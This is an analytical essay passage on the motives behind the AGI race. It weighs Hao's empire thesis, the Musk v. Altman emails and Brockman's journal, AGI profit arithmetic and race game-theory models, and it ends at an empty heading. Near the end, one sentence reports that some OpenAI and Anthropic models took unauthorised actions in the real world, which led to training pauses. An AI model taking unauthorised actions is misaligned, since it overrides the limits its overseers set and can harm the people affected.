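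Competition between AI companies counts against the comparison less than it seems to, because Hao treats each company as a separate empire, and the British, French and Dutch empires also competed. Still, ChatGPT customers can switch to Claude or Gemini in minutes, while Kenyans under British rule could not choose another empire. Competition may also explain why a lab grabs data and power, since its leaders may expect to lose if they don't, even if they have no wish to dominate anyone.

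The most important objection about motives is that companies with no interest in AGI have behaved in much the same way. OpenAI copied its method of filtering text from social media companies such as Facebook, whose moderators in Kenya have sued the company and voted to unionise, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*. Between 2016 and 2020, makers of self-driving cars relied on low-paid data workers in Venezuela, then in a severe economic crisis. Hao met a Venezuelan refugee who sometimes waited four weeks for a task that paid a few dollars and stopped going for walks on weekdays in case she missed a task. Google applied to build a data centre in Cerrillos three years before ChatGPT came out, when its cloud business already needed data centres.

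Hao's thesis began with such cases. In 2019 she started noticing companies that went to poorer countries for cheap labour or weak privacy laws, including facial recognition companies that collected images of Black faces in South Africa. Her 2022 series, *AI Colonialism*, put much of the blame on the industry's profit incentives. These practices would probably continue without belief in AGI, so by the but-for test the belief doesn't cause them.

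Hao could reply that belief explains how much the companies take. She says that DeepMind talked about AGI for years without treating it as a race, and that OpenAI turned it into one by using far more data and computing power. This is plausible, since a cloud company with no interest in AGI might well have paid Kenyan workers $2 an hour but would have had little reason to plan for 250 gigawatts.

### From effects to motives

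Suppose we know only that OpenAI's contractor paid people less than $2 an hour to read descriptions of sexual abuse. A company that wanted profit might allow this to save money. One that wanted power might do so to expand faster, and one run by believers might think that ending poverty justified it. If the low pay is about equally likely under all three explanations, it shouldn't change how likely we think each one is.

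Harm is stronger evidence of a company's motives if the company knew about it and could have prevented it cheaply. OpenAI could have paid Sama another $200,000, doubling what it paid, and required that the money go to the workers. If OpenAI knew what they earned, its failure to do this suggests that it didn't care much about them, but not that it wanted to rule them. Similarly, the leaders who told Hao that their methods will increase inequality expect and accept that result, but we would need other evidence to show that they want it.

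The history of empires shows the risk of inferring intent from results. The directors of the East India Company often opposed new conquests because wars were expensive, but the Company's territory grew anyway. In 1883 the historian John Seeley wrote that Britain seemed to have conquered half the world "in a fit of absence of mind". Later historians have disputed this using letters and orders that showed what officials were trying to do, which the empire's size alone could not show.

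Hao could therefore be right about the companies' conduct even if nobody at OpenAI wants an empire. Regulators and courts can often act on conduct alone. The activists in Cerrillos forced Google to change its cooling system by arguing about water, without having to prove why the company wanted the data centre.

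## What OpenAI's founders wrote about money and control

In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, now the company's president, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission. The case, Musk v. Altman, made public emails from 2015 to 2018 and parts of Brockman's journal. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. Outsiders can now compare both accounts with what the founders wrote at the time.

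### Getting there before Google

In May 2015, Altman told Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he then ran. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this message and most of the founders' other emails about money and control.

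Altman based his argument on rivalry. Even if someone was bound to build AGI, though, another competitor could make it arrive sooner and leave less time for safety. Neither man raised this problem in his emails that spring.

A month later Altman proposed that five people govern the lab: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The lab would use AGI for "individual empowerment" and the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all." The plan spread the benefits of AGI widely but left the decisions to a few rich men. Altman probably saw no contradiction, because the plan divided control among five people and he was comparing it with Google.

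Musk feared DeepMind more than Google's other AI teams. In November 2015 he suggested calling the new lab "Freemind", to contrast with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). The following February he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought its chance of creating what he called a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Musk did not explain in these emails what DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had done to make him suspicious.

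By December 2016 this fear had begun to make Musk doubt the nonprofit structure he had helped design. He told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that it might have been a mistake because it reduced the sense of urgency. He was willing to reconsider the structure if it made OpenAI slower than DeepMind.

The early emails contain less about getting rich. In February 2016 Brockman reported that founding staff got $275,000 a year plus a small share of Y Combinator, which he valued at roughly another $260,000. One of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. These researchers were well paid, but they gave up a lot of money to work at OpenAI. That is evidence against greed as their main motive at the time, though it doesn't show whether they came for the mission or for the work and the colleagues.

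The founders also knew the mission helped them hire. Their draft of the public announcement in December 2015 promised to spread AI technology as broadly as possible. While drafting it, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent".

Three weeks after the launch, someone wrote to Musk that publishing AI research openly could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever largely agreed. He wrote that if AI suddenly began to improve very fast, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open publication would help any unscrupulous person with enough computers. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI. Musk answered "Yup" to Sutskever's message, which also said that the "Open" in the name meant everyone should share the benefits, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science".

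Sutskever's reason for secrecy was safety, so the email is evidence that the mission was a motive. His reason for openness is more awkward, because he called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI didn't entirely hide its reservations about openness. In a draft answer for *Wired* in March 2016, Brockman wrote that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. But he didn't mention recruitment, and researchers who joined because they believed in open science might have wanted to know about it.

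### Why the nonprofit stopped looking like enough

In the summer of 2017 the founders concluded that AGI would need far more computing power than they had expected. In a July report, Sutskever urged them to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". With enough funding, he wrote, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". He was describing money as a means of gaining influence over AGI.

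The next day Brockman recorded Musk's view that a nonprofit had been right at first but might no longer be. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plans to lead the world in AI and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman proposed a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, then a government project at an unknown date.

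The founders then had to decide how to divide a company they had not yet created. In late August, Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, wrote down what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. They would accept near-total control by Musk for two or three years if he gave the company five to ten hours a week, but they would not accept any arrangement that might leave one person with absolute control of AGI. They also wanted larger stakes, each somewhat more than a tenth of Musk's. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that they should go and start a company.

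Around the same time, Musk's money manager told him he had withheld the usual quarterly $5 million donation to OpenAI and asked whether to keep withholding it. Musk said yes. OpenAI depended on his donations, so this put pressure on the other founders, whatever his reason.

In September Brockman and Sutskever proposed shares of 51.2% for Musk and about 11% for each of the other three. In an email that month, Musk proposed that he appoint four directors and the others hold three seats, giving him a majority. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because the board would grow to 12 or 16 members. With 16 directors, his four would have a quarter of the votes, the smallest share he was comfortable with.

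In a selection of emails it published during the lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) sums up Musk's terms as "majority equity, absolute control, and to be CEO". His email is milder, since he expected to lose his majority. But he also wanted new board members to need the approval of all but one of the existing directors. Any two of his appointees could therefore have stopped the board from growing, so his majority would have ended only with his consent.

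### "Honest Thoughts"

On 20 September 2017, when they were close to signing, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They said they had kept quiet about several concerns because they feared losing both men as partners. The email is the most revealing document in the case, because Sutskever and Brockman question the motives of all four founders, including their own.

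They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want this, but the negotiation had shown them that "absolute control is extremely important to you". For example, he had insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know who was in charge. They expected him to keep control as the company neared AGI, whatever he intended at the time. They added that all of them feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis, so it made no sense to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose.

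This is good evidence about Musk, though not proof. The writers had watched him negotiate for weeks and noticed a conflict between what he said and what he insisted on, which is the best way to tell a stated motive from a revealed one. But they were also his opponents in a negotiation over shares and votes. A person can also want control for the sake of the mission, if he honestly believes that other people would misuse AGI and so trusts only himself with it.

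They told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked. "How does it connect to your political goals?" They praised his judgement in the same passage and credited him with standing firm on long-term control when they had been ready to ignore the issue.

They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they had not objected to Musk's control because they thought "our equity is good enough, so why worry?" People rarely admit this in writing. The admission is more credible than a claim of good intentions, although confessing to a fault can also make a writer seem trustworthy. It also identifies a decision that money affected. By their own account, the two of them thought AGI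 could produce a dictator, but for a few weeks they were prepared to accept that risk in return for shares.

They said they would give up equity and personal control, and even make themselves easy to fire, if Musk would work with them on other terms. Musk never tested the offer. He replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" and that he would not fund OpenAI until they committed to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who paid for them to create a start-up. In other words, he thought they were after money. Less than an hour later he added that the terms they had been discussing were no longer available.

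Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In the emails made public, he didn't answer the question about his motives. Two days after the confrontation, Zilis reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, had found their messages childish at times, and wanted ten days away to think.

### Brockman's journal

Brockman kept a journal through these months, and Musk's lawyers obtained it for the trial. The line they used most was "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

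Reports disagree about when Brockman wrote the entry. Local News Matters dates it to August 2017 and Fortune (2026) to September 2017. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) gives 21 August 2018. Atkins' *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (2026) places it days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. The year 2018 is almost certainly wrong, because Musk had left OpenAI's board by February 2018, and in the same entry Brockman called this "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. If Sherwood News has the right day and the wrong year, the entry dates from 21 August 2017, in the middle of the negotiation with Musk.

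Brockman's goal of a billion dollars was ambitious but not absurd. He and Sutskever proposed taking 11% each, and his share would have been worth a billion once the company was worth about $9 billion, if no later investors reduced it.

Brockman was also thinking about control. He wrote in his journal that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In "Honest Thoughts", he and Sutskever said that the hope of money had made them too willing to accept those terms, but in the journal Brockman thought the terms were bad for him financially too. Both principle and self-interest may have given them reason to back out.

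At the trial Brockman said a billion dollars would make all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. In an earlier deposition he said that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but that "it definitely mattered", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026). That seems a fair reading of the journal entry. A person can want to build AGI for the benefit of humanity and also want to be very rich, and nothing in the journal shows which he would have chosen if he could have had only one.

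Brockman also disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. He had put no money into the company and had never made the $100,000 donation he promised in a 2015 email asking someone else to donate. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Brockman whether he had given the nonprofit the $29 billion beyond his original goal. Brockman eventually conceded that he had not, according to Local News Matters. The Information reported that Musk's side argued this fortune conflicted with OpenAI's founding documents because they ruled out running it for anyone's "private gain".

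The size of Brockman's stake is weak evidence of what he wanted in 2017, because nobody could have been sure then that it would be worth so much. His decision to keep it is better evidence of what he wants now. He replied in court that the nonprofit's stake was worth as much as $200 billion, which made the nonprofit one of the best-funded charities in the world. If so, the nonprofit gained far more than he did, but his reply doesn't explain why he needed $30 billion.

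### The dispute over context

OpenAI responded to Musk's use of the journal in January 2026 with *The truth Elon left out*. It accuses him of cherry-picking and prints longer extracts, mostly from Brockman's notes from 6 November 2017. By then the talks about a for-profit had failed, and Musk wanted the others to commit to the nonprofit on his terms.

Musk's lawyers had quoted Brockman as writing that if OpenAI became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". The full note does help Brockman, because it shows he was giving a reason not to make a promise. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because that would turn out to be false if they then changed the structure. He also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

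Other lines Brockman wrote look no better in context. One was "the true answer is that we want him out". He also predicted that in a fight over converting to a for-profit, Musk's story would "correctly" be that they had not been honest about still wanting one without him. OpenAI says they had shared this preference with Musk and his staff. That account doesn't easily explain why Brockman expected Musk's complaint to be correct.

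Both sides have also quoted Musk selectively. His lawyers said he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour, but notes of a call in September 2017 show him asking how to move from a nonprofit to something that was essentially philanthropic and also a corporation. He added that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". In its 2024 timeline, OpenAI says that Musk questioned the nonprofit structure in November 2015, and quotes him preferring an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit. But in another email that month, which The Verge describes, he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", an American tax-exempt charity.

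Musk wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, which by OpenAI's account would have brought an immediate budget of a billion dollars and more later. Brockman wrote in the November notes that they would have preferred a for-profit of their own, "but we prefer the non-profit to tesla". They were desperate for computing power and still turned down the richest offer they had. That choice is more revealing than any of the disputed lines. It is good evidence that independence mattered more to them than speed, though it doesn't show whether they wanted independence to protect the mission or to stay in charge.

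Brockman's pride was also at stake. He wrote that if they could raise the money themselves, they would show Musk that they could "outperform him even at something he's great at".

### Musk's money and Altman's testimony

Musk's conduct fits OpenAI's mission less well than his emails do. In November 2015 he told the others to announce $1 billion in funding and promised to cover whatever nobody else gave. He ended up giving about $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). In June 2017 he hired the researcher Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI to work at Tesla and wrote that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me". That October he told a Neuralink co-founder to feel free to recruit OpenAI's staff. Someone who put OpenAI's mission first would probably not have helped his other companies hire its staff while warning that it was losing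 to DeepMind.

According to OpenAI, Musk said he needed a majority of the shares because he wanted $80 billion to build a city on Mars. If that is accurate, he wanted the money for a mission other than OpenAI's. In November 2017, Zilis told Brockman that Musk would not risk his personal fortune on OpenAI or give up on Mars. Brockman wondered "why not" if Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything.

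In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy suggested to him that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla as its "cash cow", and Musk forwarded the idea, calling it the only path with any hope. He left the board in February. His fear of Google gave him a reason to want more money behind OpenAI, but both of his solutions, a company he controlled and a merger with Tesla, would also have put him in charge. The emails don't show how much each motive mattered, because he never had to choose between beating Google and running the project.

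Altman testified about the earlier negotiation on 12 May 2026. He said Musk claimed to want control only at the beginning but would not sign a contract saying so. In what Altman called a "particularly hair-raising moment", the co-founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died. Altman recalled that Musk had not thought about it much but said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman told the jury he was not comfortable with this.

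The story supports the concern in "Honest Thoughts" that Musk's control might never end. But Altman told it as a defendant, nearly nine years after the conversation, about a man who now ran a competing lab. By Altman's account, Musk was improvising an answer to a question he had barely considered. The 2017 emails are better evidence that Musk wanted control, and they don't depend on Altman's memory.

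Altman is harder to accuse of greed than Brockman. He has said repeatedly that he has no direct stake in OpenAI, though he confirmed in court that he holds an indirect interest through Y Combinator. He testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million at the start. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports his testimony that the founders had started OpenAI partly to keep AGI out of a single person's hands, "no matter how good their intents are". In 2023 the board fired him. Former directors testified that the reasons included concerns about his honesty and his resistance to their oversight. Employees protested, he returned within five days, and two of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. That history fits a wish for control, but he may also have wanted to come back because he thought the board had made a terrible mistake.

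### What the court decided

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in January 2026 that the case should go to trial, and she quoted Brockman's journal in her order. Her ruling meant only that the parties disagreed about facts that a trial would have to settle. Musk wanted Altman removed and any damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. Giving up the money suggests that he was not suing to get richer, but he would still have benefited from damage to a competitor.

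On 18 May a jury of nine deliberated for two hours and found unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the jury did not rule on the merits and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, and the verdict does not clear the founders of greed.

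### Sorting the evidence by motive

The table classifies the main documents by the motive they support best. The last column gives the most plausible alternative.

| Date | Document | Best evidence of | Could also reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman's proposal to Musk | Rivalry with Google | Mission, since a nonprofit would own the technology |
| January 2016 | Sutskever on not sharing the science | Mission | Rivalry for staff |
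| February 2016 | Musk on DeepMind | Rivalry | Mission, if DeepMind really was dangerous |
| July 2017 | Musk and Brockman on China | Rivalry | Money, as both already favoured a for-profit |
| August 2017 | Zilis's notes on the negotiation | Control | Money, as the founders also bargained over shares |
| Probably August 2017 | Brockman's "$1B" entry | Money | Control, as he wanted to escape Musk |
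| September 2017 | Musk's plan for the board | Control | Mission, if he trusted nobody else with AGI |
| September 2017 | "Honest Thoughts" | Control for Musk, money for its writers | Mission, as they risked losing their main donor |
| November 2017 | Brockman's notes on Tesla | Control | Mission, if Tesla's shareholders would have come first |
| January 2018 | Brockman's reply to Musk on strategy | Mission | Rivalry, as he called the moral high ground a "tool" |
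| May 2026 | Altman on Musk's succession | Control | Rivalry, as Musk owned a competing lab |

In this table, "control" covers both the wish to command AGI and the wish to stop somebody else from commanding it. The founders nearly always wrote about the second. They first wanted to stop Hassabis, and later three of them wanted to stop Musk. Both wishes lead people to try to build AGI first, so they have the same effect on the race until someone proposes to share power. Brockman and Sutskever offered to give up their own control if the structure prevented a dictator. Musk also offered to give up control, but only later and without committing to it in a contract.

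Brockman's billion was personal wealth, but most of the founders' discussion of money was about paying for computers and salaries. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, and that the people he had spoken to had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Investors would not have supplied billions without some prospect of a return, which is enough to explain that decision, though the founders' own greed may have made it easier.

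Rivalry with Google is the motive that appears earliest and most often in the founders' writing. Altman cited it as a reason for founding the lab, and Musk cited it as a reason for changing the lab's structure and then for leaving. If Google had not owned DeepMind, the founders might still have started an AI lab, but they would have needed another argument for starting it so urgently.

### What the documents leave out

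Lawyers selected the emails, many of the passages are redacted, and each side published extracts that suited it. Even a complete set would have gaps, because the founders settled many questions about money and control in meetings and calls. Altman's private views would be most useful on fundraising and hardware, but when he offered to discuss those subjects with Musk in December 2018, he preferred "not to put either of those in email".

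Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that two weeks of testimony had produced no "smoking-gun document". The judge said the trial depended on whom the jurors would believe. Historians reading the founders' emails also have to decide what to believe. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were writing to Musk, their largest donor, who was afraid of DeepMind, so they had a reason to sound afraid of it too. When Brockman told Musk in 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", he was also asking Musk to support a major expansion.

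Brockman's journal is better in this respect. According to the Los Angeles Daily Journal, it was important in the case because it captured what an executive privately believed before there was a lawsuit. But people also justify themselves in private, and a diary can preserve a passing mood. On the same day, Brockman condemned one plan as morally bankrupt and admitted wanting Musk out. The journal contains sentences that could be quoted to argue either that he was greedy or that he was scrupulous.

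The record is also uneven. Brockman wrote the most about his feelings, so he looks the most conflicted. Altman, who ended up running the company, wrote short, practical messages, and the record contains no written answer from him to his colleagues' question about his primary motivation. Hassabis appears only as other people imagined him. No comparable private papers have come out of DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta or DeepSeek, and OpenAI's founders may have been unusually quarrelsome.

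Nearly all of these documents date from before OpenAI had a popular product or a large investor. They are good evidence of why a few people started one lab and fought over it, but they contain little about the shareholders, customers and governments that OpenAI has had to satisfy since.

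## Profit and rivalry as explanations

OpenAI's founders argued about money and control before they had anything to sell. By 2026 the leading labs had customers, shareholders and strong competitors, which suggests two explanations for the race that don't assume unusual beliefs. Companies may be trying to build AGI for the money it would earn, or because they fear what will happen if a competitor builds it first.

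### What AGI would be worth to its owner

Anthony Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* that most companies are honest about wanting to raise productivity and make profits. They say less about why this would take AGI rather than ordinary AI. His explanation goes roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary AI makes workers more productive, while AGI could replace them one for one.
2. Wages are a large part of the world's economy, which produces about $100 trillion a year.
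3. Companies expect that people won't pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, but that an employer will pay that much to replace a worker.
4. So AGI could bring in trillions of dollars a year that lesser tools could not.

OpenAI's definitions of AGI support him, particularly the reported threshold of $100 billion in profits in its agreement with Microsoft. The threshold helped determine when Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's newer technology, which was to happen once OpenAI reached AGI. It is therefore good evidence of what Microsoft wanted from the deal, but weak evidence of the motives of OpenAI's researchers.

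AI companies do not seem to need AGI to charge high prices. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 11,900 businesses each pay Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. They are paying for systems that fall short of most definitions of AGI. Still, Anthropic is moving towards what Aguirre describes. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company wants millions of autonomous AI "collaborators" to work on assignments lasting weeks.

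A company can rationally spend a fortune on AGI even if it expects to fail, as long as success would pay enough. The figures in this example are illustrative assumptions, except for the size of the world economy.

| Assumption | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| World output | $100 trillion a year | $100 trillion |
| Share of output that goes to wages | 50% | $50 trillion |
| Share of that work AGI takes over | 20% | $10 trillion |
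| Price of AGI relative to the wages it replaces | 50% | $5 trillion |
| One company's share of the market | 20% | $1 trillion |
| Profit margin | 40% | $400 billion a year |

Suppose these profits begin in the sixth year and last for 20 years. At a discount rate of 10%, which makes a dollar next year worth about 91 cents today, they are worth $2.1 trillion now. Call this V. Let C be what the company spends, also in today's money, and R what it would get back by selling ordinary AI if AGI never came. If p is the probability of success, the bet pays when:

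pV + (1 − p)R > C, or p > (C − R) / (V − R)

With spending of $600 billion, the lowest probability at which the company breaks even depends heavily on the other assumptions:

| Case | Lowest probability |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AI brings back nothing | 28% |
| Ordinary AI brings back $400 billion | 12% |
| Ordinary AI brings back $550 billion | 3% |
| Ordinary AI brings back nothing, and competition cuts the profit margin to 10% | The bet never pays |

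With these numbers, a small chance of AGI justifies the spending only if ordinary products would cover most of the cost. If they would cover all of it, the company should spend the money even if AGI is impossible, so the prospect of AGI isn't needed to explain the spending. Competition matters just as much, because several companies that reached AGI together would drive down its price. The hope of huge profits therefore depends largely on reaching AGI well before rivals.

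This kind of argument can also justify too much. Nobody knows what AGI would earn, so an enthusiast can always choose a value of V large enough to outweigh a tiny probability. The calculation leaves out harm to anyone outside the company. If AGI had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the company's maximum loss in the calculation would still be $600 billion.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

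Anthropic's finances are easier to check than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to publish a registration statement, known as an S-1, before selling shares. OpenAI submitted its own confidentially, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026), so its figures come from what it has told investors. Anthropic's third-quarter results below come from Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and OpenAI's come from Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

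| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 45% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating result | Adjusted profit of 11% of revenue | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Stock market | Trading since 19 November 2026 | Listing expected in 2027 |

The operating results are not directly comparable. Anthropic's adjusted profit excludes pay in shares and some other costs, and under standard accounting rules the company made a small operating loss. Its S-1 also includes an $80 billion loss for the first half of 2026. Nearly all of that loss came from convertible notes, loans that lenders can exchange for shares, which rose in value along with the company. Tully calculates that without this and a few other items, Anthropic made $1.62 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. Its revenue in the same months of 2025 was $1.16 billion.

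Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital investment in that half-year because it mostly rents its computers. Suppliers such as Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX pay for the data centres, and Anthropic has signed contracts with them worth $630 billion. It must pay about $441 billion of that whether or not it uses the capacity, which is about six and a half years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. These contracts made sense only if Anthropic expected demand to grow enormously. Its leaders may have been counting on AGI, but they could also have expected such growth because revenue had risen fourteenfold in a year.

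The offering raised about $79 billion for the company, based on the price and share numbers that Anthropic (2026) announced. Existing shareholders sold only 2.4% of the shares on offer. Mowshowitz adds that a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company for as long as they like. This suggests that the founders want more than a quick fortune, though insiders often sell little when a company first lists.

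OpenAI's revenue grew from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, but the company lost $21 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, it spent about $2.10 for every dollar it took in. Altman had called advertising in ChatGPT "unsettling" and a last resort, but OpenAI introduced it in February 2026. By August, the adverts were on course to earn $1 billion a year. In December, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted employees to focus on short-term revenue rather than on adding users.

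These decisions show that OpenAI badly needs money, but not what it wants the money for. A company that cared only about profit would sell adverts, but so would a company that wanted AGI above everything and was losing nearly $11 billion a quarter.

Customers' gains from AI are harder to measure than their spending on it. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, found that an AI assistant helped customer-support staff resolve about 15% more problems an hour. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, even though they thought the tools had made them faster. Both studies used systems much weaker than the agents of late 2026. The number of large customers has grown so fast that many of them must be finding the newer systems useful, but some of their spending is probably a bet on future gains, like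 the investment in the labs.

The race depends on profit at its present size. Without investors who expect a return, OpenAI couldn't cover its losses and Anthropic would struggle to meet its contracts. But those investors don't have to expect AGI, since someone could also buy the shares expecting AI to become only very good office software.

### How companies can race without wanting to

In the simplest model of rivalry, two labs each decide whether to race or hold back. Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell of the table, and higher numbers are better.

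| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B holds back, company A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. So A should race whatever B does, and B should reason the same way. Both end up with 2, when they could have had 3 by both holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

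Neither lab has to be greedy or devout to race. A payoff of 1 might represent bankruptcy for one lab and someone reckless controlling AGI for the other. But the labs do have to expect that AGI is possible. If nobody did, they would be competing only to sell ordinary software.

Many people inside the labs describe their situation this way. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all companies. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's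 S-1 shows that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

A company that offers to slow down if everyone else does need not change anything until someone can arrange it, so its conduct is better evidence of what it wants. After some of their models took unauthorised actions in the real world, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated. Yet OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. That is consistent with the payoff matrix, but also with a company that never much wanted to slow down.

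The outcome changes if the labs are frightened enough of AGI itself. Suppose each lab decides that racing alone would probably end in disaster, and lowers the value it places on that outcome from 4 to 2.5. Each lab's best response to a competitor that holds back is then to hold back too. The labs might still race out of distrust, but an agreement that each could verify would be enough to stop them. People who fear AGI in anyone's hands are therefore easier to bring into an agreement than people who fear it only in a rival's.

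In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how a race to build AI affects safety. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely, from 0 (as good as winning itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

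If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each of them chooses:

s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

When the enmity between teams (e) and the importance of skill relative to recklessness (μ) are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk rises to 80%, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by cutting precautions. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely in this version of the model. Increasing μ also lowers the risk, because teams then gain less from being reckless.

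The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they are. In the same example, this knowledge raises the average risk from 50% to 67% with two teams, and from 80% to 83% with five. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its lead is small can't take many precautions without losing it.

This doesn't mean secrecy is always safer, because the teams in the model can't make agreements. In practice, a company may need to observe its rivals to check whether they are keeping an agreement. The model also treats all teams as equally careful by nature, so it can't show whether a cautious newcomer such as Anthropic sets an example that outweighs the danger of adding a competitor.

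Enmity is the part of the model that people can most easily change. OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a safer project that was close to AGI fits a team with almost no enmity, whereas its founders' fear of DeepMind fits a team with a great deal of it.

Rivalry can also lead a company to adopt a goal that sounds religious. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company can now want recursive self-improvement simply because its competitors are pursuing it, whereas Singularitarians wanted it because they thought it would transform the world.

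### Competition between the United States and China

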